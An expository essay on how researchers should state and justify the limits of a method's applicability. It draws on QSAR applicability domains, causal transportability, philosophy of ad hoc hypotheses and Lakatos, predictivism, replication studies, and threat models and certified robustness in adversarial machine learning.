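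The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) list five things a model should have: a defined endpoint (the property to predict), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, measures of how well it fits and predicts, and a mechanistic interpretation "if possible". So a regulator can accept a domain without a theory to explain it, which Patty's rule would not allow.

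Chemists compute an applicability domain from the training compounds in several ways. A bounding box takes the lowest and highest value of each descriptor in the training set and accepts any compound within all of those ranges. A convex hull is tighter, since it is the smallest convex region that contains every training compound. Neither can detect an empty region in the middle of the training data. Distance rules accept a compound if it is close enough to the center of the training set or to its nearest training compounds. Density rules estimate how thickly the training compounds cluster around each point and reject compounds in sparse regions, including those in the middle of the data.

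Leverage is a common distance rule. *Machine Learning Prediction of Transthyretin Binding for Thyroid Hormone Transport Disruption* gives the formula as

$$h_i = x_i^T (X^T X)^{-1} x_i, \qquad h^* = \frac{3(p+1)}{n}$$

Here $x_i$ is the list of descriptor values for compound $i$, $X$ is the table of descriptor values for the training set, $p$ is the number of descriptors and $n$ is the number of training compounds. A compound is outside the domain if $h_i$ exceeds $h^*$, which is three times the average leverage of the training compounds when the model includes a constant term.

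With one descriptor and a constant term, the formula reduces to $h = (1 + d^2)/n$, where $d$ is the compound's distance from the training average in standard deviations. The threshold is $6/n$, so a compound is outside the domain if $d^2 > 5$, which means it is more than about 2.2 standard deviations from the average. With several descriptors, $d$ becomes the Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for correlations between descriptors. For five descriptors, the cutoff for $d$ is about 4.1.

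These rules can give different results for the same compound, and so can different ways of combining them. *GenoITS*, a tool that predicts whether chemicals damage genetic material, runs four domain tests and accepts a compound that passes any one of them. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012) describes a stepwise approach in which a compound must pass all four stages.

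Many chemists do not specify a domain for their models. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models*, which covers models of thyroid hormone disruption, found no explicit domain for 32 of them, about 37%.

### Whether error rises outside the domain

An applicability domain is useful only if predictions are worse outside it. Sahigara and colleagues tested this on two models of bioconcentration, the build-up of a chemical in living things. Each model used five descriptors and was trained on 378 compounds. The near holdout contained 95 compounds that the models' developers had split off at random from the same dataset. The more distant holdout contained 108 compounds from another source, the software package EPI Suite.

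For each rule, Sahigara and colleagues counted the compounds outside the domain and subtracted the typical error inside it from the typical error outside it. The errors are on a logarithmic scale, where 1 unit is a factor of ten. The table shows some results for the first model.

| Rule | Outside, near set (of 95) | Extra error outside | Outside, EPI Suite (of 108) | Extra error outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
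| Bounding box | 0 | – | 2 | 1.80 |
| Convex hull | 22 | −0.05 | 31 | 0.37 |
| Euclidean distance to center | 7 | 0.15 | 12 | 0.75 |
| Mahalanobis distance to center | 6 | −0.17 | 5 | 0.16 |
| Density | 29 | 0.16 | 46 | 0.37 |

Across both models and all ten rules, error on the EPI Suite compounds was higher outside the domain in 18 of 20 comparisons. On the near set, it was higher in 12 of the 17 comparisons in which a rule excluded anything. Two of those 12 gaps, 0.859 and 0.908, are probably misprints, because removing the excluded compounds barely changed the model's accuracy. So error tends to rise outside the domain, more reliably when the test compounds are less familiar. But some of the evidence comes from very few compounds. The 1.80 in the table is based on two, and Sahigara and colleagues note that three badly predicted EPI Suite compounds, which several rules excluded, account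 for much of the improvement in accuracy.

The rules also exclude compounds that the model predicts well. The density rule excluded 31% of the near set, even though those compounds came from the same source as the training data. *QSAR Development for Plasma Protein Binding* therefore judges each rule by both the accuracy it gains and the share of chemicals it still covers.

The density rule explained much of the drop between the two test sets. The first model's predictive score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.797 on the near set and 0.616 on EPI Suite, a difference of 0.18. Among compounds inside the domain, the scores were 0.831 and 0.766, a difference of 0.065. The second model's drop disappeared inside the domain, where it scored slightly higher on EPI Suite than on the near set.

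A performance drop concentrated outside a model's applicability domain could result from limited scope or from reliance on a regularity specific to the development data. The domain can therefore help users avoid unreliable predictions, but it can't establish whether the model overfitted.

A more basic problem with copying this practice for searched methods is that there may be too few training items. The chemists drew their boundary from 378 compounds. The corresponding items for a method are the models and tasks in its development set, and there may be only three. With fewer training items than descriptors, $X^T X$ has no inverse, so leverage can't be computed. Researchers with so few tasks have to rely more on knowing how the method works.

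### Carrying a result to a new population

Distance rules also don't show which differences matter. A new task may be unusual in ways that don't affect the method, just as a compound may be unusual in ways that don't affect the property. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) addresses this problem with a theory of transportability. A causal effect is transportable if researchers can work out its size in a new population from experiments in the old population and passive observation of the new one.

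A selection diagram represents the differences between the two populations. It starts from a causal diagram that both populations share, with arrows from causes to effects. Researchers then add a square node, labeled S, with an arrow into each variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations. When they leave out an S arrow, they assume that the variable gets its value in the same way in both populations. If every variable has an S arrow, they can learn nothing about the new population from experiments in the old one.

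In their first example, researchers run a randomized trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. Age has an S arrow. The outcome does not, which means that people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities. The result then carries over after reweighting by age:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

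In this formula, $do(x)$ means that the researchers assign the treatment, $y$ is the outcome, $z$ is an age group, and the asterisk marks New York. Suppose 60% of younger people and 30% of older people recover under treatment. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are younger, the recovery rate there is 51%. If 40% of New Yorkers are younger, the formula gives a predicted rate of 42%.

Reweighting by the wrong variable can introduce an error. Suppose the researchers recorded language proficiency instead of age, and proficiency differs between the cities. If New Yorkers are just as old but learn the language earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting by proficiency would distort it. If New Yorkers are older, the result needs adjusting. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that the recorded data can look the same in both situations, so researchers have to use knowledge of the causes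 to decide whether to adjust.

Some results can't be carried over at all. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, prove this for a small example with a treatment, an outcome and a hidden trait that affects both. The outcome has an S arrow. Half the people have the trait, and when nobody intervenes, people take the treatment exactly when they have it. In the old population, the outcome is good when treatment and trait differ, meaning that a person has one without the other. Two theories about the new population are possible:

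- The rule is reversed, so the outcome is good when treatment and trait match.
- The outcome is always good.

Without an intervention, treatment and trait always match, so observers of the new population would see only good outcomes under either theory. But if researchers treated everyone there, half the people would have a good outcome under the first theory and all of them would under the second. The old experiments can't distinguish the theories, because both theories make the same predictions about the old population. Distinguishing them requires an experiment in the new population or a further assumption.

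Researchers who study AI methods can usually run that experiment by trying the method on a new model. Reweighting still gives them an expected gain to compare with the result. Suppose a method gains 12 points on questions where the student's untrained answer is usually right, and nothing on the rest. If 75% of the development questions are of the first kind, the overall gain is 9 points. If only 25% of the far holdout's questions are, the expected gain is 3 points. A measured gain near 3 would suggest that the method works as before on a less favorable mix of questions. If the method lost 4 points, something other than the mix must have changed.

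Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Researchers who draw a selection diagram commit to a domain, because each missing S arrow is an assumption that others can dispute. They make no such commitment if they only list everything that might go wrong in a new setting.

### The argument that every method has limits

People sometimes defend a method that failed on a distant holdout by pointing out that every method has limits. The argument runs roughly as follows:

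1. Every method works only under some conditions.
2. A failure outside those conditions is not a fault in the method.
3. Therefore this failure is not a fault in the method.

The first premise, that methods have limited domains, is hard to deny. The OECD's explanatory notes describe QSAR models as "inevitably associated with limitations", and nobody expects a method for training language models to work on every task.

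The second premise is also reasonable, since a narrow method can be very useful. Siponen and colleagues describe how scientists often split a broad model into several narrow ones because each is more accurate. Psychologists, for example, once treated memory as a single faculty and now distinguish several kinds with different mechanisms. A method that achieves most of the possible improvement on one type of task may be more useful than one that gains a point on every type.

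But the first premise establishes only that the method has limits. The conclusion also requires that this particular holdout lies beyond them. Every bridge has a maximum load, but an engineer investigating a collapse still has to find out whether the traffic exceeded it.

If a method's domain is defined as the set of places where it works, the missing premise is true by definition, but then "it was outside the domain" only repeats that the method failed. Philosophers of science know this problem from laws with exceptions. Earman and Roberts (1999) discuss an economic law that predicts a rise in price under certain circumstances. Natural disasters and sudden irrationality could prevent the rise, and the list of exceptions is endless. If economists add "so long as nothing interferes", the law may mean only that the price will increase unless it doesn't.

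On Strevens's account, a mechanism can give "nothing interferes" a definite meaning even if nobody can list the exceptions. This keeps the claim from being empty, but researchers still need evidence that something interfered in a given case. That evidence has to be something other than the failure itself, such as a missing prerequisite that they can measure. For example, a chemist who rejects a prediction as out of domain can cite a leverage value that depends only on the compound's structure and the training set.

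The argument could also be used to excuse an overfitted method. A method that owes its whole score to luck on 200 development questions is limited too, to those 200 questions. Since overfitted and sound methods both have limits, finding that a method has limits can't make either explanation more likely. The argument does show that failure on a far holdout doesn't prove overfitting.

The claim made about a sound method may still be wrong. *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, a proposal to make psychologists state and justify the populations their findings apply to, warns that readers otherwise assume the broadest possible generalization. FORRT's *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, a glossary entry on these statements, adds that readers should assume any condition the researchers leave out doesn't affect whether the result will replicate. By that standard, if a team publishes a method for "language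 models" and it works only on Qwen, the team's claim was false, and restricting it after the failure doesn't make the original claim true.

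## Narrowing a claim after a failure

When a method fails on a distant holdout, researchers often keep the method and restrict the claim. This can be the right response, but it can also just shield the claim from evidence against it. Philosophers of science have debated the difference for decades. They call an assumption "ad hoc" when someone adds it to a theory only to save it from a failed test.

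In one of their examples, everyone believes that bread nourishes until bread from one region of France makes people ill. Someone then amends the claim to "all bread nourishes, except bread grown in that region". The amended claim fits every loaf so far, but it seems like cheating.

Bread does sometimes make people ill. Smithsonian magazine's *How Deadly Bread Bewitched a French Village* describes a baker in Pont-Saint-Esprit who received strangely gray flour in August 1951 and baked with it anyway, causing weeks of havoc. Ergot is one known cause of poisonous bread, whether or not it was in that flour. According to the U.S. Forest Service's *Ergot*, this fungus infects cereals, most often rye, and replaces the grain with a dark fungal body that poisons people who eat it. So someone could also amend the claim to "all bread nourishes, except bread made from grain infected with ergot". Few people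 would object to this restriction, even though it too would be added after a failure. Philosophers disagree about what makes it better.

### Testability and independent support

Karl Popper considered a hypothesis ad hoc if it was introduced to explain a particular difficulty and could not be tested independently. The ergot restriction is clearly not ad hoc by this standard, because it implies that infected rye from any other country will also make people ill.

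But the regional restriction can also pass if it means that bread from the region does not nourish, since anyone can test that with another loaf. If it only withdraws the claim for that region, it implies nothing about bread there. In *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, Schindler agrees with earlier critics who doubted that the amended claim is any less testable than the original.

A case from physics is also awkward for Popper. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light traveled through a medium called the aether, and Michelson and Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through it but found nothing. Lorentz and FitzGerald saved the theory by proposing that objects contract in the direction of motion by just enough to hide the effect. Popper cited this as a hypothesis that nobody could test independently. Adolf Grünbaum then pointed out that it had a further testable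 consequence, which the Kennedy–Thorndike experiment had refuted, and Popper conceded the point. Yet Einstein had objected to the hypothesis as ad hoc, and Lorentz himself admitted that inventing special hypotheses for each new result was somewhat artificial.

It is also easy to add testable content without improving the original claim. Votsis (2016), in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters Within*, takes the hypothesis that the sky lights up with thunderbolts whenever Zeus is angry, and adds to it the claim that objects near the Earth's surface fall with an acceleration of about 9.81 m/s². The combination is testable, but the part about Zeus is no better than before.

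Votsis calls two parts of a hypothesis disjointed if, roughly, they have no true consequence in common, the truth of one does not change the probability of the other, and anything they imply together follows from one of them alone. "The method works on chat but not on code" comes close to being disjointed if nobody knows of a connection between the halves. But if the method depends on the student's zero-shot predictions, that one fact supports both halves.

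Many philosophers want a hypothesis to be testable and to have independent support. They call it ad hoc if its only evidence is the evidence that prompted it. Their usual example is the unseen planet that Adams and Le Verrier each proposed in 1845–46 to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Astronomers found the planet, Neptune, in 1846. On this view the proposal was ad hoc until then, but Schindler notes that there is no evidence that astronomers of the time thought so.

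Schindler also argues that a hypothesis can have independent support and still be ad hoc. Some creationists might respond to fossils by claiming that God put them in the rocks. If the claim covers all fossils, every new fossil fits it, but the claim is still ad hoc. One could reply that another fossil is too similar to count as independent evidence. (The same applies when a team claims its method works "except on code" and supports the exception by showing that the method fails on a second code benchmark.) A more serious case is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how particles get their mass. Physicists complained that it had too many arbitrary features, and the discovery of the Higgs particle did not resolve those complaints.

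These cases show that "no independent support" is a poor definition of "ad hoc", but they don't make independent support less valuable. Once the Higgs particle was discovered, physicists had good reason to believe in it, even if they found the theory arbitrary. Independent support is likewise the best reason to believe a restriction on a method, though researchers often have to decide whether to propose a restriction before they have any such support.

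### Reasons from the theory

Schindler proposes that a hypothesis introduced to save a theory is ad hoc if neither the theory nor accepted background knowledge gives a good reason to believe it rather than its opposite. The reason must come from a theory that has evidence of its own, since otherwise people could invent a theory to justify any hypothesis.

His example is the motion of Mercury and Venus, which never appear more than about 28° and 47° from the sun. In Ptolemy's system, with the Earth at the center, each planet moved on a small circle whose center moved around the Earth. To explain the limits, astronomers added a rule that the centers of these two circles always lie on the line between the Earth and the sun, though nothing else in the system required it. Copernicus placed the orbits of both planets inside the Earth's orbit around the sun, so from Earth they can never appear far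 from the sun.

This account gives sensible results for the earlier examples. Newton's mechanics gave astronomers a reason to expect another planet near Uranus. Biology gives us a reason to expect trouble from infected grain, but we know nothing about bread that would lead us to expect trouble at a regional border.

But some hypotheses that were ad hoc by this standard turned out to be right. Planck proposed that energy is quantized only to fit measurements of radiation, and physicists worked for decades to find a deeper reason for it. To explain why the stars don't appear to shift as the Earth moves, Copernicus proposed that they were much farther away than anyone thought. That clashed with the accepted theories of his day, and astronomers could not detect the shift until the nineteenth century. Schindler accepts both cases and treats the rule against ad hoc hypotheses as one consideration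 among several, which scientists may override when nothing else fits the facts. So if a restriction is ad hoc, that is a reason to doubt it, but the restriction may still be true.

Another difficulty is that people can find reasons after the fact. Lorentz explained his contraction by assuming that the forces between molecules behave like electrical forces, and he later admitted that he had thought of this only after proposing the contraction. Schindler judges that Lorentz's reasons were not good, partly because the explanation required a kind of equilibrium that does not exist. Physicists knew enough to check that, but explanations of why a training method failed are harder to check, and a plausible one is easy to write.

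### Lakatos and Euler's formula

Mathematics offers a cleaner example, because a proof sets out exactly why a claim is supposed to hold. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, imagines a class discussing Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If a polyhedron has $V$ corners, $E$ edges and $F$ faces, the formula is

$$V - E + F = 2$$

A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces. The teacher presents a proof by the mathematician Cauchy:

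1. Imagine that the surface is made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. There is now one face fewer, so $V - E + F$ should be 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Remove the triangles one by one, in a suitable order. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so the total again stays the same. The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, which gives 1.

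The pupils then think of awkward solids.

| Solid | $V$ | $E$ | $F$ | $V - E + F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Two tetrahedra joined along one edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Square picture frame with mitered corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Small cube sitting on a larger cube | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |
| Cube with a square hole drilled through it | 16 | 24 | 10 | 2 |

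A pupil called Delta insists that the hollow cube is not a polyhedron and redefines a polyhedron as a surface, which makes the hollow cube two polyhedra, one inside the other. When a classmate brings up the joined tetrahedra, Delta adds that exactly two faces must meet at every edge. *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations* (Bağçe and Başkent, 2009) traces how the definitions keep changing as the class considers a star-shaped solid, for which the total is −6, and then the picture frame. Another pupil sarcastically suggests that Delta define a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the formula. Lakatos calls Delta's approach monster-barring. Researchers do the same if their method fails on a task and they then decide that the task was never a proper weak-to-strong task.

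Beta, a more reasonable pupil, accepts the counterexamples and lists them as exceptions. Beta now claims that the formula holds for all polyhedra without cavities, tunnels or "multiple structure". Lakatos calls this exception-barring. In *Proofs and Refutations*, the teacher prefers it to monster-barring but asks how Beta can know that the list is complete. The list is incomplete, because the small cube on a larger cube has none of the listed features and still gives 3. It also excludes some polyhedra that satisfy the formula, such as the drilled cube, which has a tunnel and is an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016).

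Beta also tries to be safe by limiting the formula to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. That claim is true, but it leaves out many other polyhedra that satisfy the formula. An L-shaped block, for example, is not convex, but its 12 corners, 18 edges and 8 faces satisfy the formula. The proof doesn't use convexity either. A team whose method failed on code would be doing the same if it limited its claim to English-language chat without knowing whether English or chat mattered to the method's success.

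The teacher finds the step of the proof that fails and turns it into a condition. Lakatos calls this lemma-incorporation, a lemma being an intermediate claim in a proof. A picture frame with one face cut out won't stretch flat, so step 1 fails for it. The teacher therefore restricts the formula to "simple" polyhedra, those that will stretch flat once a face is cut out. This condition also excludes the hollow cube and the joined tetrahedra, without the teacher having to list them.

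But the small cube on a larger cube is simple, so the teacher goes back to the proof. The top of the larger cube is a ring-shaped face around the small cube. Drawing one diagonal across the ring adds an edge but does not cut the face in two, so step 2 fails. The improved claim is that the formula holds for simple polyhedra in which any diagonal divides a face into two pieces.

Only the teacher's approach derives the restriction from the reason the proof works. Delta can exclude a solid without looking at the proof, and Beta can list exceptions or retreat to convex solids without looking at it either. The teacher can explain why each condition is there, and anyone can check the conditions on a new solid before counting its corners. The teacher's conditions are scope conditions as defined earlier.

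This approach has limits too. The teacher missed the problem with step 2 at first and could have missed others. The conditions may also be stricter than necessary, because they describe where the proof works, and the formula may hold in other cases. The drilled cube violates both conditions but still satisfies the formula, because the effects of the tunnel and the two ring-shaped faces cancel out.

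Few AI methods come with a proof. The nearest equivalent is an explanation of what each component contributes, which researchers can establish with ablations. That explanation is an empirical claim, so researchers still need to test any narrower claim they derive from it.

### Whether a predicted limit counts for more

Two teams might propose the same restriction, "this will not work on code", and have the same evidence for it, but one wrote it down before the method failed on code and the other afterward. Philosophers call the first a prediction and the second an accommodation. Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly when the evidence was predicted than when it was accommodated.

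The best-known argument that correct predictions support a claim more than fitting known results does is a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down 100 results in advance, ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Nearly everyone would trust the second person. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so the second person almost certainly has a reliable method, while the first has given no evidence of one.

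Restrictions that researchers fit after a failure have a further problem, which is that there are usually many to choose from. Suppose a method worked on some of five tasks and failed on the others, and the team considers 20 yes-or-no properties of the tasks that might explain the pattern. If a property has nothing to do with the method and each task has it with a probability of one half, it will match the pattern with a probability of 1 in 32. If the 20 properties are independent, the chance that at least one of them matches is

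$$1 - \left(\tfrac{31}{32}\right)^{20} \approx 0.47$$

A team that named one such property in advance would have only a 3% chance of matching the pattern by luck. In a related argument about scientific theories, Hitchcock and Sober say that people who build a theory with all the data in hand may overfit those data, but can't overfit data they haven't used.

On the opposing view, timing is irrelevant in itself. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some other reason for it, and that this reason makes the hypothesis more credible, so a lucky guess gains no credibility from having come first. Votsis makes a similar objection to accounts of ad hocness that depend on what a scientist set out to explain. If two scientists arrive at the same hypothesis, but only one was trying to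 explain a certain fact, these accounts would make the hypothesis both ad hoc and not ad hoc.

Accommodated data can also sometimes be good evidence. In an example by Colin Howson, someone draws many tickets from an urn and uses the share of black tickets to estimate the proportion in the urn. The draws support the estimate very well, even though the estimate came from them. Dellsén also argues that researchers are more likely to have manipulated data they predicted than data they accommodated. A team that has publicly predicted a failure on code has a reason to want one and can easily get one by tuning the method badly.

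Several critics of predictivism seem willing to accept weak predictivism, the view that prediction is only a sign of other merits, and much of the disagreement disappears if that view is right. Hitchcock and Sober themselves conclude that it no longer matters who predicted what if we can inspect two theories and compare their scores directly. Marc Lange points out that if the 99 coin tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads, the person who watched them is about as credible as the person who predicted them, because everyone can see the pattern.

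By the same reasoning, a prediction should count for little when a limit is obvious from the method's design. For example, a method that reads a model's output probabilities clearly can't work on a model that doesn't provide them. Most limits are less obvious, and readers usually can't tell how many other restrictions a team considered, so a prediction on record should count for a lot in those cases.

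Teams can also predict one part of a restriction and fit the rest. John Worrall discusses a comparable case in physics. The wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of sodium light, so physicists calculate it from an interference pattern. The pattern supports that wavelength only if there is separate evidence for the wave theory. Similarly, if a team uses its failures to set a threshold of 70% zero-shot accuracy, it needs other evidence that zero-shot accuracy is what matters.

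### Hidden moderators in psychology

Psychologists have tested a similar excuse on a large scale. When a replication fails, defenders of the original finding sometimes appeal to a hidden moderator. A moderator is anything that changes the size of an effect, such as the participants' age or culture. The defenders argue that the effect is real but that some unmeasured difference in the new sample or setting suppressed it. This is a limited-scope explanation that doesn't state where the effect should hold.

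Even so, it has a testable consequence. If differences between settings can switch an effect on and off, the size of the effect should vary a lot when many labs run the same study. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) measured this variation for 28 published findings in *Many Labs 2*. They registered their plans in advance and had other researchers review the protocols. They then ran each study on about half of 125 samples, which together included 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories.

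Fifteen of the 28 findings replicated, meaning that the effect was in the original direction and statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The median effect size was 0.60 standard deviations in the original studies and 0.15 in the replications.

Effects varied significantly between samples for 11 of the 28 findings, but most of these were among the findings with the largest effects. Only one of the effects that averaged close to zero varied significantly. Klein and colleagues also estimated $\tau$, the standard deviation of the true effect across samples, which exceeded 0.20 for only one finding. The order of the tasks and whether people took part in a lab or online made very little difference.

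Suppose a hidden moderator makes an effect 0.60 in a quarter of settings and zero in the rest. The average effect would then be 0.15, the same as the median in the replications. But $\tau$ would be $0.60 \times \sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or about 0.26, and at most one of the 28 findings varied that much.

So differences between samples are a poor general explanation for the failed replications. *Many Labs 2* can't rule out a moderator that was the same in every replication, such as a change in society since the original study. It is also weak evidence about how often AI methods have limited scope, since two model families may differ in more relevant ways than two groups of people do. But researchers can still check whether a method's gains vary across holdouts. If it gains 10 points on some far holdouts and nothing on others, some difference between the holdouts probably matters. If it gains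 almost nothing on any of them, a hidden condition is a much less plausible explanation.

### Tests for a restriction

None of these accounts provides a complete definition of a legitimate restriction, but together they support three practical tests.

**Researchers can state the restriction without naming the failures.** A restriction like "except bread from that region" only records where the failure happened. A condition about ergot also covers grain that nobody has examined yet. Monster-barring and lists of exceptions usually fail this test.

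**The restriction follows from how the method works.** Lemma-incorporation does this for a proof, and Schindler's requirement of a theoretical reason is similar. The account of how the method works needs its own evidence, or researchers could repeat Lorentz's mistake.

**The restriction makes a new prediction that can fail.** The prediction must come from the restriction itself, unlike the statement about falling objects that Votsis added to the Zeus hypothesis. In his later work, Lakatos applied a similar standard to whole series of theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on him, he called a series progressive if each new version predicts new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating otherwise. A method that gets another exception after every far holdout, with no successful predictions in between, is degenerating in this sense.

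A restriction can pass all three tests even if the method isn't worth much. For example, "This works only where the most frequent answer is usually correct" is a legitimate restriction, but it would discourage most people from using the method.

Wen and colleagues proposed that their idea requires good zero-shot predictions. This restriction passes the first test and probably the second. It also leads to a new prediction, that the idea should work on easy code problems that the untrained student already judges well and fail on mathematics problems that the student judges badly. If the idea fails on the easy code problems too, the team should drop the restriction rather than add an exception for easy code.

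## Threat models as stated limits in adversarial machine learning

Researchers can avoid much of the argument over ad hoc restrictions by stating a method's limits when they publish it, before anyone reports a failure. People who study attacks on machine learning models, for example, expect every proposed defense to come with a threat model, which describes the goals, knowledge and abilities of an attacker the defense should withstand.

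The norm of stating a threat model grew out of repeated failures of defenses. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change too small for people to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong label. Researchers call inputs designed to cause such mistakes adversarial examples, and they soon proposed dozens of defenses. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counts 18 that turned out to be weaker than reported. Many papers also never stated what the attacker was allowed to do. Some proposed ways to detect adversarial examples without saying whether the attacker could adapt to the detector. When other researchers got past these detectors, it was unclear whether they had refuted the papers' claims.

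*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) called for threat models that were both precise and realistic. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues stated the norm most fully in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), where they called the threat model "an integral component of the defense itself" and argued that a scientific claim must be falsifiable. If a team says only that its classifier is robust, it can dismiss any failure as something it never meant to cover. Critics can also refute the claim trivially, since an attacker with no constraints could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

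### Goals, knowledge and permitted changes

The attacker may aim to cause any mistake or one specific mistake. The developers of a malware detector may care only about harmful programs that it classifies as harmless.

Assumptions about knowledge range from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the model, to black-box, where the attacker can only send it inputs, sometimes a limited number. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. A defender may keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out from the model's answers. So defenders can't assume whatever limits on the attacker's knowledge suit them.

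For images, researchers usually limit the permitted changes by size. If $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel $i$, two common measures of size are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any pixel, and the $L_2$ norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images. A model's loss under the threat model is then

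$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

In words, this takes the worst permitted change to each image $x$ with label $y$, and averages the resulting loss over images.

The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology has since included goals, knowledge and capabilities in its 2025 taxonomy, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database.

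### Failures inside and outside the bound

Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defense claimed to resist changes with an $L_2$ norm of at most 1.5. If someone finds a change within that limit that fools the classifier, the claim is false. Fooling it with a larger change shows something useful about the defense's practical value but does not break the defense, because it "never claimed to be robust to this type of attack".

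Suppose the images have 28 × 28 pixels with values from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel by 0.05 gives an $L_2$ norm of 0.05 × 28 = 1.4, which is inside the bound, while changing every pixel by 0.1 gives 2.8, which is outside. Anyone can do this calculation without knowing why the classifier failed. The disputes about weak-to-strong training on code, however, depend on an explanation that nobody has tested.

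The bound limits the change, not how the attacker finds it. This matters because a defense can overfit to the attack used in training and fail against a different attack within the same bound. Carlini and colleagues insist that a threat model must not constrain the attacker's approach, so developers can't excuse this failure by saying they meant to defend against only the first attack. Developers must also try hard to defeat their own defense with attacks designed specifically for it. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) says that critics, in turn, must follow the defense's threat model exactly.

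A defense can pass this test and still be of little use. Madry and colleagues designed a classifier of handwritten digits to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. By 2018 many researchers had tried to break it within that bound, and none had succeeded. Gilmer and colleagues discuss what happened when they dropped the bound and required only that people could still clearly recognize the original digit. The defense's robustness fell to 0%. This result did not contradict Madry and colleagues' claim, which covered only changes within the bound, but it would matter more than that claim to anyone planning to screen real images.

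### A limit derived from a proof

Unlike the 1.5 in the earlier example, which the defenders picked, a certified radius is a calculated and proven bound. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, show how to get one for any classifier, however large.

Their method adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel, classifies the noisy image, repeats this many times and returns the most frequent answer. Suppose the base classifier gives the top answer with probability at least $p_A$ and any other answer with probability at most $p_B$. Then the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change with an $L_2$ norm below

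$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius is 0.64 when $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, and 1.16 when $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B. Changing the image by $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. Cohen and colleagues ask which base classifier would lose the most A answers from this shift, out of all those that give A with probability at least $p_A$ before it. The worst one has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. After the shift it answers A with probability

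$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is above one half when $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, and the right-hand side is the formula for $R$ when $p_B = 1 - p_A$. Every other classifier does at least as well, so the guarantee needs no assumptions about how the base classifier works.

This limit comes out of the proof, like the teacher's conditions in Lakatos's dialogue. Cohen and colleagues also prove that these probabilities alone cannot certify a larger radius, because for any change beyond $R$ some classifier with the same probabilities would give a different answer. The classifier actually in use may keep giving the same answer well beyond $R$, but the proof doesn't show whether it does.

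The table shows ImageNet results at the best noise level for each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the answer is correct and provably stays the same within the radius.

| $L_2$ radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small. A radius of 1.0 allows someone to change a thousand pixels by 8 each, on a scale of 0 to 255. The guarantee also has a small chance of error, because Cohen and colleagues have to estimate the probabilities by sampling. A certified answer is stable but can still be wrong. A user can compute a radius for any new image, but the 49% is an average over one test set and could fall on images from another source, like any other accuracy figure.

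### Limits chosen for convenience

Gilmer and colleagues' main complaint was that a stated limit can be precise and true but have little to do with what anyone needs. They found that more than fifty papers on defenses used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image from the dataset and may only make changes with a small norm. Many of these papers cited security as their motivation, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes. For example, papers often mentioned attacks on stop signs that would confuse self-driving cars, but a vandal could simply knock the sign over.

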